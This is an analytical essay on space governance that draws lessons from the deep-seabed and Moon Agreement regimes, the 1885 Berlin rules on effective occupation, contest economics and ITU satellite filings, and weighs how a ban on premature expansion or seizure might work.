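On 6 September 2026 President Trump claimed on Truth Social that the Moon belongs to the United States, posting a picture of it with an American flag and the caption "The Moon is ours". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported the post in *Трамп "присвоил" Луну* ("Trump 'appropriated' the Moon", 2026). Infox.ru's *Трамп опубликовал изображение Луны с подписью «Луна наша»* (2026) points out that the post contained no legal decision about ownership.

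If this had been a formal claim of sovereignty, it would have had no legal effect under Article II and would have contradicted the disclaimer Congress included in the 2015 law. The United States doesn't seem to have followed it with a formal claim, and no other government seems to have replied officially. Their silence probably doesn't matter, because international lawyers treat silence as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a response, and a picture on social media hardly does. A proclamation would call for a response, so governments that wanted to preserve the rule should object to it promptly and in writing.

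An order that Trump signed at the end of 2025 may have more practical effect. Infox.ru reports that the order provides for a crewed mission to the Moon by 2028 and the first work on a permanent base by 2030. Under Article VIII, the United States would lawfully govern its own modules there without owning any of the Moon.

### Making seizure clearly illegal

Haqq-Misra proposes a three-part test for comparing ways of governing interstellar missions, and the first part is consistency with the Outer Space Treaty. An expansion ban would fit Article II well, but it would restrict the freedom in Article I, so it would need the consent of the countries it bound.

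The second part concerns whether countries are likely to accept the arrangement, judging by their past behaviour. Based on agreements on the oceans, Antarctica and the Moon, Haqq-Misra expects that some or all major spacefaring countries will oppose any new organisation with authority over them, that they won't all accept compulsory sharing of resources, and that too few of them will sign any new space treaty for it to matter. A ban could do without compulsory sharing, at least while it lasted, but a ban with a new treaty and a powerful enforcer would face the other two obstacles.

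These expectations come from only a few cases, and Haqq-Misra calls them a working hypothesis that could be wrong. The Outer Space Treaty is a counterexample. In January 1967, two and a half years before anyone landed on the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up any right to claim it. Each had reason to fear the other would get there first. Governments might accept a ban on expansion under similar conditions, while the outcome of the race is still uncertain.

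The third part covers technical capability, political feasibility and whether people could sustain the arrangement long term. Haqq-Misra developed these requirements for settlements that have to keep their inhabitants alive, so not all of them apply directly here. For a ban, technical capability would mean being able to detect a prohibited launch in time to stop it. Political feasibility would require a believable route from present politics to an agreement, and nobody has yet described one in much detail.

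MacAskill suggests that governments interpret existing law so as to make seizure clearly illegal. This could avoid some of these obstacles, because it doesn't need a new treaty. Under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, later agreements and consistent practice among the parties help determine what a treaty means. Badreddine (2025) argues that countries that want mining have already strategically used practice to shift the interpretation of Article II a long way from what newly decolonised countries intended when they helped draft it. Other governments could push in the opposite direction by declaring that exclusive control of a whole celestial body is appropriation "by any other means", whoever exercises it and whether or not anyone claims ownership.

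That would settle the asteroid case without banning ordinary mining. Article VI would then require governments to refuse a licence for the replicator, at the only stage when refusing would still work. But the declaration would carry little weight unless the United States and China both supported it, and by itself it would forbid keeping a star but not sending a probe to one. Haqq-Misra observes that a country bound by a treaty can obey it, withdraw from it or ignore it. A clear rule would make withdrawing from the treaty or ignoring it more embarrassing, which matters a good deal while a government still needs allies and trade, but very little once it controls the Sun.

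## Sharing ownership, as tried for the deep seabed and the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from owning the Moon but leaves open who may profit from it. Governments have twice tried to settle both ownership and profit before anyone began mining, once for the deep seabed (the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction) and once for the Moon. Each time they declared the place the common heritage of mankind, which means that nobody may own it and an international regime shares out its benefits. Most industrial countries eventually joined the seabed regime, but the United States has not. None of the five countries that have landed a working spacecraft on the Moon belongs to the Moon regime.

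### Pardo's warning

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, raised the matter of the deep seabed on 1 November 1967 in a speech of more than three hours. His reasoning, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), closely resembled today's case for an expansion ban. He argued that new machines would soon open up a huge unowned area, and that the law of the time encouraged whoever had the machines to take it. A few countries might use them to achieve "near-unbreakable world dominance". Pardo expected a scramble bigger than the colonial one in Asia and Africa, and he asked governments to consider international control before events became irreversible.

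The valuable resource was manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal that lie loose on the ocean floor. Pardo took his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, who estimated that a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process and would yield metal worth $40 to $100. He also estimated that the Pacific's nodules held enough copper to last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land.

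Pardo was looking about a decade ahead. He quoted an American congressman who had asked "why the rush?" and insisted there was none. Fifty-nine years later nobody mines the deep seabed commercially, so the congressman was right about the timing. But Pardo may still have been right to start early. The treaty he asked for took 15 years to negotiate and another 12 to come into force. Those 27 years are nearly as long as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for dismantling Mercury.

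### The moratorium of 1969

Borgese's *Law of the Seas Conference* lists non-recognition of further claims to sovereignty over the deep sea among Pardo's original points. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) put that point into resolution 2574 D and added a ban on mining. Until an international regime existed, states and persons were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and nobody would recognise a claim to any part of it.

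This is probably the closest thing to an expansion ban that governments have voted on. It covered companies as well as states, and it was to last until states agreed on a regime. It had no enforcer or fixed end date, and it rested on a General Assembly resolution, which is generally not binding.

The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) records 62 votes for, 28 against and 28 abstentions. Another eight countries were absent, so slightly under half of the UN's members supported the resolution. The United States had wanted the Assembly to require two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and the resolution met that threshold with two votes to spare. The committee vote two weeks earlier, 52 to 27, would have fallen one vote short.

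Which states opposed the resolution mattered more than the vote totals. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Norway all voted no in committee, according to the roll call in a UN press release that the law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969) sent to its colleagues. Goldie (1983) writes in *A Note on Some Diverse Meanings of "The Common Heritage of Mankind"* that no major maritime state supported the resolution in the final vote either.

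Malta also voted no in committee, although its ambassador had started the discussion. Its delegate, Victor Gauci, objected that the text tended to penalise countries that had not yet claimed anything beyond their own jurisdiction. The moratorium applied only "beyond the limits of national jurisdiction", and states had not agreed where those limits lay. A coastal state that wanted to mine could move its limit outwards and mine the area it had added, while states that had claimed less stayed bound. Christopher Phillips, speaking for the United States, predicted "a race to grab and hold the seabed". Canada, France and Norway warned of the same danger.

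Coastal states did then extend their claims, and national zones now cover more than a third of the ocean. The resolution can't have caused all of that, because several Latin American countries had claimed zones of 200 nautical miles years before. Still, an expansion ban in space could easily repeat the drafting mistake. If it applied "beyond existing space operations", it would reward whoever extended its operations fastest. Setting the limit at a fixed distance from the Sun would avoid that incentive.

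Phillips proposed instead that mining be allowed as long as it didn't affect where the boundary was eventually drawn, and that the future regime protect investments companies had already made. That might be reasonable for a few ships collecting nodules, which could take only a tiny fraction of the stock before negotiators finished. It would be a bad rule for industry that doubles every year, because protecting early investments could mean letting whoever won the race keep what they had taken.

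### Who ignored it

In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, claimed exclusive rights to a nodule deposit in the Pacific, but the US government declined to recognise the claim. In 1978 a consortium led by the nickel company Inco lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules in a trial. Neither led to commercial mining. Metal prices were too low to justify the cost, so the moratorium probably had little to do with it.

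The direct challenge came in June 1980, when President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the US government license Americans to mine the international seabed. Goldie quotes the reply of Canada's ambassador at the treaty talks: "We deplore it." West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan nonetheless passed their own laws within about two years. Although the United States was the leading opponent of the UN's moratorium, its act disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and imposed a shorter moratorium, allowing no commercial recovery before 1988.

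### One phrase with several meanings

In December 1970 the UN General Assembly voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to declare the deep seabed and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". The United States voted in favour.

It could do so because the declaration never defined the phrase. Many developing countries took it to mean that all nations owned the minerals jointly, so mining was allowed only on behalf of an international authority. The United States thought that the freedom of the seas still allowed mining until it accepted a treaty that changed the rules. When Congress passed its act, critics objected that the declaration had instantly become customary law. They also argued that the United States had accepted the developing countries' interpretation by voting for the declaration.

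Goldie, who defends the American position, answers that a customary rule needs both settled practice and a belief that the law requires it, particularly among the states most affected. The states able to mine had shown neither. He was probably right about the law as it then stood, at least on mining. He also rightly warned that proclaiming a principle before agreeing on its meaning "merely sows the dragon's teeth of a war of words".

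The same thing could happen to an expansion ban if governments prohibited "premature settlement" without defining "premature". They might all vote for the ban, then disagree about whether it applied when somebody built something.

### How Part XI was meant to work

Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) tried to turn the phrase "common heritage of mankind" into working rules. Article 136 applies the phrase to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls "the Area", and to its resources. Article 137 forbids any state, company or person to appropriate any part of the Area, and forbids recognition of any such appropriation. Rights in the resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and a new body, the International Seabed Authority, is to act on its behalf. Part XI also requires that mining benefit mankind as a whole.

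Article 137 fills two of the gaps in the Outer Space Treaty by explicitly covering resources as well as companies and persons. It also allows a miner to lawfully acquire minerals by recovering them under the Authority's rules.

The Authority, based in Jamaica, has an assembly of all members, a council of 36, and provision for a mining company of its own, the Enterprise. To give the Enterprise somewhere to mine, the Convention used a version of the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. A company or state applying to mine has to offer an area large enough for two operations, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over all its data on both. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant gets the other.

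Suppose the whole area is worth 100. An applicant who divides it into 70 and 30 will be left with 30, so the best division is 50 and 50. But this works only if the Authority knows what the applicant knows. Otherwise the applicant could pass off the 70 as the poorer part and keep it, so the duty to hand over data matters as much as the division.

The rule is attractive for asteroids because it gives latecomers something without stopping the first mover. But half a site is useful only to someone who can work it, and this weakness would be much worse in space. A first mover could use its own half to build industry that doubled every year, and by the time anyone else reached the other half, they might be unable to do much to hold it.

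Contractors are working in the reserved areas of the seabed, but they are not the users Pardo had in mind. Nauru sponsors one of them, NORI, and Tonga sponsors another, TOML, but both contractors are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

### Why industrial states refused, and what changed their minds

The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan announced in July that it would not sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. All three objected mainly to Part XI, under which miners would have to help a state-backed competitor enter the business, accept limits on output and follow rules that others could later change.

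Ratifications came almost entirely from developing countries, so the Authority's future members had little money or mining technology. The Soviet Union's collapse had discredited planned economies, and the expected mining boom had not happened. In 1994 governments negotiated an agreement that formally implements Part XI but removes most of what the industrial states disliked.

| | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
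|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member governments had to finance it | They owe nothing, and the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Mining technology | Contractors had to sell it to the Enterprise if it couldn't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise has to buy it on the open market or find a partner |
| Output | A ceiling linked to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling |
| Changing the system later | A review conference could bind every member once three-quarters ratified | Amendments first need the council's approval |
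| Blocking a council decision | Usually took a quarter to a third of the members | Three of the four members in the investors' group can do it |

The ban on claims, the Authority and the reserved sites all survived. The Convention came into force in November 1994 and now has 172 parties by the United Nations count, including Germany, Britain, Japan, Russia and China. The agreement keeps a council seat open for the United States, which signed it in 1994, but the Senate has never approved the agreement or the Convention.

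Developing countries had wanted technology, capital and influence over production, but they gave up most of each to persuade the countries that could mine to join. They still had a promise that the proceeds would be shared, though both the Convention and the 1994 agreement left the formula to the Authority.

### A deadline that settled nothing

The 1994 agreement also tried to stop governments from blocking mining indefinitely by failing to write the rules. A state whose company wants to mine can require the Authority's council to finish its regulations within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider an application. Nauru invoked this clause in 2021 on NORI's behalf, and the council missed the July 2023 deadline.

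Governments then disagreed about whether the clause required the council to give provisional approval or allowed it to examine an application and refuse. The clause specified a deadline and what would trigger it, but was ambiguous about what would happen once the deadline passed. A temporary ban on expansion would need to specify more clearly what becomes legal when it ends.

The Authority's July 2026 meetings ended without agreement on the mining code, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) ("Deep-sea mining"). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the council did extend one contested exploration contract.

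Many governments no longer want the code soon. More than 40, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, oppose mining for now or support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that supports a moratorium. Britain has reversed its position since voting against the 1969 moratorium, but that moratorium was meant to stop anyone from taking the minerals before governments agreed on shares, while the new one is about damage to the ocean floor.

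The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors. The contracts don't permit commercial mining, but they give each contractor a reason to press for it.

### What happened when a non-party acted

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 act, including those for international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. An American licence was now a serious alternative to one from the Authority.

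The process was well advanced by late 2026 but not complete. In August the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles these applications, published the company's request in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). NOAA then certified the exploration application, an important step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA had withheld material the public was entitled to see (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

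On 9 November the company expected decisions on the exploration licence and the mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies are following. On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals (2026) announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant with the act.

The Metals Company is still enforcing its rights under the international regime while applying to mine under another. Its subsidiaries NORI and TOML have taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court the Convention set up for such cases. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the chamber's first contentious case and the first judicial test of the limits on the Authority's discretion. One holdout state was enough to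 let the company use both regimes, and this gives it a bargaining position that contractors from member states lack.

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that part of the law binds the United States anyway. He thinks the duties to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects beforehand are customary law and don't depend on accepting the bargain over who gets the minerals. Mining stirs up plumes of sediment that drift outside any licensed area, so a licence can't confine the effects to the country that issued it. Mathlouthi suggests that the Authority's council ask the chamber for an advisory opinion, which needs no American consent. He also writes that the United States "has begun to license" commercial recovery, but that statement was premature in October.

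*Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes treating unauthorised nodules the way fishing regimes have treated fishing by non-parties. States can't bind a non-party by treaty, but these regimes have constrained non-parties by refusing port access to offending ships, restricting sales of their catch and limiting subsidies. Similar measures could hurt unauthorised miners, because nodules are worthless until somebody processes and buys them. The Metals Company has tested processing in Japan, which is a party to the Convention and has promised not to recognise claims made outside it.

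In space, governments would have to apply the equivalent pressure much earlier, because a self-replicating probe, unlike a mining ship, never needs to return to port. Before launch, the probe's owner needs rockets, chips, launch sites and investors, and other governments could withhold some of those. But they might have little to withhold from a country that already had nearly all the world's launch capacity.

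### The Moon Agreement's unfinished bargain

The Moon Agreement used the seabed negotiations' central phrase, "common heritage of mankind", before anyone had settled what it meant for the seabed. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus in December 1979. It covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth, which includes Mercury and the asteroids but excludes other stars.

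The Moon Agreement's main provisions on ownership are in Article 11, which declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No part of the surface or subsurface, and no natural resources "in place", may become anyone's property. The parties commit to setting up an international regime to govern exploitation of the resources when it "is about to become feasible". The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

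The text doesn't specify what the shares are or who decides when exploitation is about to become feasible. It also leaves unclear whether anyone may mine before the regime exists.

The argument for an implied moratorium starts from the promise to create a regime. A country that mined the best deposits before the regime existed could leave it with little to govern. Developing countries had also argued for a decade that common heritage forbade unilateral seabed mining, and they had no obvious reason to accept less on the Moon.

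Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and an American negotiator, told the UN space committee in 1979 that the agreement imposed no moratorium. The text supports him, since the drafters could have copied the ban in the 1969 resolution but didn't, and the words "in place" suggest that someone may own a rock after removing it. Article 6 separately allows missions to use lunar minerals to support themselves, but only in the course of scientific investigation, so it would not cover an export business.

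Even if Hosenball was right that the agreement contained no moratorium, it could have the same effect by deterring investors. Suppose a mine would cost $10 billion and return $13 billion. If there is an even chance that a later regime will take half the revenue, the expected return falls to $9.75 billion, which is less than the mine would cost, so nobody builds it.

The L5 Society, an American group founded in 1975 to promote space settlements like those the physicist Gerard O'Neill had designed, campaigned against the Moon Agreement. It argued that the agreement would deter private investment and leave future settlers under the control of governments that had no part in the work of settlement. The Society hired a lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, who had worked on the seabed negotiations, and many of its members wrote to Congress. Senior senators urged the administration not to sign, and the United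 States never signed.

The Moon treaty probably had a deeper problem than the L5 Society's campaign against it, although the society's admirers and critics both tend to credit it with killing the treaty. The campaign certainly helped in Washington, but other spacefaring governments avoided the treaty too. The Soviet Union, which the society didn't lobby, never joined, and neither did China. France and India signed without ratifying.

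The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984 with five ratifications and grew to 18 parties over nearly four decades. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, about six months after signing the Artemis Accords, and left a year later, reducing the number to 17. It gave no public explanation. The two commitments are not obviously incompatible, since Australia and Mexico belong to both, but a government that wanted to join an actual lunar programme could easily conclude that the accords had more to offer.

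### Getting first movers to join

The seabed and Moon negotiations suggest that a likely leader will accept a rule against claims more readily than an open-ended promise to share. The United States accepted a rule against claims in the Outer Space Treaty and repeated it in its own seabed act, but refused both treaties that included an unfinished redistribution scheme. An expansion ban could avoid some of this resistance by leaving out redistribution, but only temporarily, because the ban is supposed to end with an agreement on who gets what.

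Timing affects how generous that agreement can be, because a power that is clearly ahead has less reason to split evenly. If racing would waste a fifth of the prize, a power with an even chance of winning can expect 40% of the prize from a race, but one with a 90% chance can expect 72%. By 1982, the companies able to mine the seabed came from a small, known group of rich countries, which may explain why developing countries had to give up so much in 1994. America's lead in launch capacity could force other countries into similar concessions over space unless governments negotiate soon.

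Fixing the benefits early also risks basing them on wrong forecasts. Part XI linked its production ceiling to forecasts of nickel demand and set fees for an industry expected to boom. The boom didn't come, and the detailed provisions became a reason to reject the treaty. A percentage would have remained suitable for longer than a ceiling or a fee. For space resources, governments might fix each party's share in advance and leave the management rules until they know what the industry looks like.

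A regime's success also depends on how many countries can stay out before it fails. The seabed regime has 172 parties, yet one absent country can still offer a company another route to mining. If that company mines a few million tonnes of nodules, it will embarrass the Authority but leave most of the seabed untouched. A single launch of self-replicating probes could do far more. The same membership might therefore work fairly well for the seabed but fail completely for other star systems.

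### The case for common heritage

Defenders of common heritage can reasonably deny that it failed, because the scramble for sovereignty over the deep ocean floor that Pardo most feared never happened beyond the coastal zones. No country claims to own any of the Area. Even the American act disclaims sovereignty, and the companies using it want permits to take minerals, not title to the seabed.

Supporters of shared ownership can also argue that the holdouts caused much of the damage. It is odd to demand that a regime drop its technology transfers, funding and production controls, then stay outside it and cite its weakness as evidence against sharing. Alejandro Olivera of the Center for Biological Diversity argues that the Authority exists to keep the seabed from going piecemeal to "whichever company can move fastest and push hardest". On this view, the American permits show why the world needs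 a common regime.

A narrower defence of the Moon Agreement is that its parties must set up a regime to govern exploitation only when exploitation is about to become feasible, which may only now be happening. In 2008 seven of the parties, including Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, defended the agreement's benefits in a joint statement to other governments, but persuaded few of them.

Some advocates look beyond treaties. In November 2026 the Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* drew on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the economist who showed that villages had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without privatising them or handing them to the state. They succeeded by agreeing on boundaries, making decisions together, monitoring use and having ways to settle disputes. The foundation is trying to provide some of the monitoring for the Moon through its Lunar Ledger,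 a registry of lunar activity it launched in 2025 with several space companies.

The villagers Ostrom studied lived beside one another, depended on the same resource every year and could punish a cheat the next season. Countries sharing the Moon would be in a somewhat similar position, since they would have to keep dealing with one another on Earth, but the same would not be true of probes on their way to other galaxies.

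The harder objection is that the seabed's good record may owe little to the law. Nodules lie under kilometres of water, and for decades nobody could mine them at a profit. The rule against sovereignty has held while there was little to gain by breaking it, and the promise to share mining revenue is untested because there has been no revenue. Commercial mining under an American permit would begin to test both, and the Convention's members would have to decide whether to turn away the first cargo.

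## Avoiding claims rules that speed up a race, as in colonial Africa

The seabed and Moon regimes avoid a race by recognising nobody's claims. Governments that intend to divide space will eventually have to recognise some. If the test for a valid claim is getting somewhere first, or building something there, each power has a reason to start before its rivals. European governments adopted this kind of test for the African coast in 1885, while saying they wanted to prevent disputes.

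### What the Berlin rules required

Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 and signed the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*. Most of the treaty concerns trade and shipping on the Congo and Niger rivers. Only two of its 38 articles set conditions for new claims.

Article 34 of the 1885 Berlin Act required any power that took new land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could "make good any claims of their own". In a protectorate, a local ruler nominally stayed in place while a foreign power controlled at least its external affairs.

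Article 35 required effective occupation, meaning that signatories had to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade and transit. According to a paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, a claim would be valid only if it was effective, and the two rules would help prevent future competition.

Rules for claiming territory could easily speed up a race they were meant to prevent. Suppose a government has an explorer's map and some old treaties covering a stretch of coast that it doesn't yet want to govern. It can wait if those documents are enough to secure its claim, but if a rival can get a better claim by sending officials and soldiers, the government has to send its own now or risk losing the coast.

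The requirement did have a sensible purpose. Without it, a government could claim half a continent by planting a flag and then keep out people who would have used the land.

### Did the rules speed up the scramble?

European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and nearly nine-tenths by 1914. These figures don't measure how much the Berlin Conference contributed to this rapid expansion, because the race had started before it. France took Tunisia in 1881, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. Germany declared protectorates in Togo, Cameroon and South West Africa in 1884, months before the conference opened.

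The rules also covered only new acquisitions on the coast, but most unclaimed land was inland. Article 34 mentions protectorates but Article 35 does not, because Britain didn't want to pay for governing all the territory it claimed to protect. A power could therefore sign treaties with local rulers, declare a protectorate, notify the other powers and put off paying for an administration.

Later research on borders also counts against giving the conference much credit or blame. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2025), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, point out that Europeans knew very little about most of Africa in the mid-1880s and had to learn about existing states, rivers and lakes before they could agree on frontiers. Fin24's *Not so arbitrary*, which reports the same research, gives the main period of border-making as 1891 to 1908 and includes the research's verdict on the "relative insignificance"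 of the conference. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, observes that legal accounts of the period give the conference great symbolic importance, while historians have often doubted that it mattered.

But governments invoked effective occupation well beyond where the treaty applied it. In August 1885 Germany challenged Spain's old claim to the Caroline Islands, in the Pacific, arguing that Spain had never governed them. *Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* reports that Colombia's minister in Washington saw this clash as an aftershock of Berlin. Portugal claimed a belt of land across southern Africa from Angola to Mozambique, and Britain objected that Portugal didn't occupy it. Portugal sent expeditions into the disputed interior, and in January 1890 a British ultimatum forced it to withdraw them.

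The Portuguese case is better evidence that the rule caused haste, since Portugal sent armed men to take control of land it had long claimed only on paper. But this is only one case, and Portugal had other reasons to hurry. The conference probably didn't start the scramble or determine its scale, but it gave governments a respectable argument for ignoring any claim that nobody had backed with force. An agreement about space could give them the same argument, even if its formal rules covered very little.

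### Who was missing from Berlin

No African government took part in the conference. The Sultan of Zanzibar asked to send a representative, and the organisers refused. Article 34 required signatories to notify only each other of their claims, so the people living on the land had no right to be told of a claim or to contest it. Paine and colleagues find that African rulers influenced later borders through the treaties they negotiated, but this gave them some say only over where the borders between empires ran, not over whether there would be empires.

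The signatories also promised in Article 6 to protect the "native tribes" and improve their well-being. The conference powers recognised the private association of King Leopold II of Belgium as the government of the Congo. He then ran the territory through forced labour, and millions of people may have died. The people the promise was meant to protect were not parties to the treaty and could not enforce it.

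As far as anyone knows, other stars have no inhabitants to dispossess, but dividing space among a few powers could still harm people who can't yet launch anything and people not yet born. Those powers might agree on a division that prevented war between them but left everyone else with only a promise of benefits. The people left out would have little reason to respect the agreement once they could challenge it, and if stars prove easy to defend, they might never be able to.

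### What a race costs

Economists have a standard model for the waste when rivals compete for one prize, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Each rival chooses how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends x and the others together spend S, its expected gain is

V × x ÷ (x + S) − x

where V is the value of the prize. Each rival keeps spending until another pound buys only a pound's worth of extra chance. When all n rivals are equal, this happens at

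spending per rival = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

With five rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 16, so together they use up 80.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spent on a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 |

This spending only affects who wins. If each of the five had spent 1, their chances would have been the same and together they would have saved 75.

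People in laboratory experiments usually waste even more than theory predicts. Sheremeta's (2013) *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* reviews 30 studies, 28 of which found significant overspending. The median excess was 72%. In one experiment, groups of two overspent by 30%, groups of four by 61% and groups of nine by 230%. For a prize of 100, that would mean totals of about 65, 121 and 293, so the larger groups lost money overall.

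Mistakes explain part of this. Sheremeta found that people with more money to spend spent more on the same prize, as one would expect if some were choosing almost at random. Others like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it. These games were played for modest sums, and governments have advisers and time to think. But governments also care about prestige, so they may not be much more restrained.

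Waste falls when rivals are unequal, because weaker ones give up. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that experiments support this prediction. In the two-player model, if one side must pay nine times as much as the other for the same chance, total spending falls from 50 to 18 and the stronger side wins 90% of the time. A race for space would therefore waste least when one power was far ahead, but everyone else would then have the least chance of a fair share. Judging a claims rule only by how much it wastes could lead to recommending a monopoly.

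### Arriving before the land is worth having

Rivals can also waste the prize by taking it too soon, even if they never fight over it. Haddock (1986), in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, gives the example of a farmer who earns 200 a year in the east and could move to an empty plot in the west. The western plot would earn 200 in year 0, and its earnings rise by 10 every year. The farmer ought to move in year 0. But if the first person to occupy the plot owns it forever, someone will accept 190 the year before to secure it, and someone else will accept 180 the year before that.

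Haddock finds that at 10% interest, someone takes the plot ten years early. Valued in year 0, the extra earnings from that year on are worth 1,100, but ten years of poor farming have already cost the same amount. So society gains nothing from the land, even though one farmer gets it without any violence.

A title that expires sooner reduces the rush. If ownership ended ten years after year 0, the extra earnings would be worth only 290, and arriving more than five years early would no longer be profitable. The losses would be about 214, so roughly four-fifths of the plot's value would survive, provided the next owner got it without another race. But a limited title to a star would work only if someone could take the star back, which distance may make impossible.

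Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, set out a more general version in which an asset's annual return grows at rate g, the interest rate is r, and claiming it has a fixed cost. Comparing their date for a race with the date a single claimant would choose gives

years too early = ln[r ÷ (r − g)] ÷ g

At 5% interest, an asset whose return grows by 3% a year attracts claims about 30 years too early, and one whose return grows by 4% about 40 years too early. The gap widens without limit as growth approaches the interest rate. The model doesn't cover growth faster than the interest rate, so it can't be used to estimate the gap for an economy that doubles every year, but the trend suggests that faster growth would make premature claims a worse problem.

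American homesteading is the usual historical example. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get 160 acres of public land almost free by living on it and farming it for five years. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) criticised this system for drawing people onto land before it was worth farming, which wasted value the land would otherwise have produced. Lueck and Miceli note that other scholars disagree. The economist Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that little was lost in the race, and that the government chose homesteading over auctions because it couldn't otherwise protect property on the frontier.

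Allen argues that the government wanted settlers to hurry because their presence helped it hold territory that others claimed. *Late Homesteading* extends the argument to the early twentieth century, when most homesteading took place. By then the military threats were gone, but the government faced legal challenges and had taken Indigenous land under questionable policies. Settlers strengthened its hold on that land. A government today can't lawfully claim the Moon or the asteroids, so it might likewise encourage its companies to occupy them, even through a rule that wasted the companies' money.

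### When first possession works

First possession is not always wasteful. Lueck and Miceli think it works best when one claimant has much lower costs than the rest, or when people can make valid claims cheaply before a race begins. If rivals know one another's costs, those with higher costs may never enter the race. The rule also spares a government the expense of surveying everything and running an auction.

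It also matters whether the first claimant gets the whole asset or only what it removes. A hunter who owns the bison he kills, but not the herd, has no reason to leave any for next year. Under the American space-mining law of 2015, miners likewise own what they extract from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself, so they race to dig it up instead of racing to claim it.

In *What history can teach us about the future of property rights in space*, the historian Rainer Zitelmann (2026) suggests giving ownership of an asteroid to whoever reaches it and starts mining, and land on Mars to whoever starts building a settlement there. He expects this to start "a genuine race", with investors paying for it, and he welcomes that. He blames the lack of property rights for some of the slow progress since Apollo. His proposal is reasonable if the problem is that nobody will pay to go, but it would be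 dangerous if AI made expansion so cheap that the first company could go on to take everything.

Haddock sees one good reason to reward whoever gets there first, which is to encourage the discovery of unknown resources. No government in the 1700s could have auctioned the radio spectrum, because nobody knew it existed. Prospectors who find a rich asteroid might deserve a reward for the same reason. But astronomers have already catalogued more than a billion stars, so governments could allocate those before anyone visits them. Auctions would remove the incentive for bidders to rush, although Haddock points out that governments might then race to become the seller.

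### Satellites that exist only on paper

Governments already run a first-come system for part of space. Lueck and Miceli note that first possessors have claimed the orbits in which a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. To make a claim, a government files a satellite operator's planned orbits and frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Operators with later filings generally have to avoid interfering with those who have earlier ones. An early filing can be very valuable, even though nobody owns the orbit.

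Filing for a satellite is much cheaper than building one, so governments have filed for satellites that may never exist. Around 1990, Tonga sought 16 positions above the equator, far more than it could use. After protests, it settled for about six, which it offered to rent to foreign operators. In 2021, Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites, when fewer than 5,000 were working in orbit.

Even before 2019, the ITU cancelled filings that operators had not brought into use within seven years. But a single satellite could preserve a claim for thousands, so this was a weak test for large constellations. In 2019 governments added deployment milestones for many constellations in lower orbits. An operator must launch 10% of its satellites within nine years of filing, 50% within 12 and all of them within 14. An operator that falls behind loses part of its claim. For example, one that filed for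 10,000 satellites and had launched 300 after nine years could keep a claim to 3,000.

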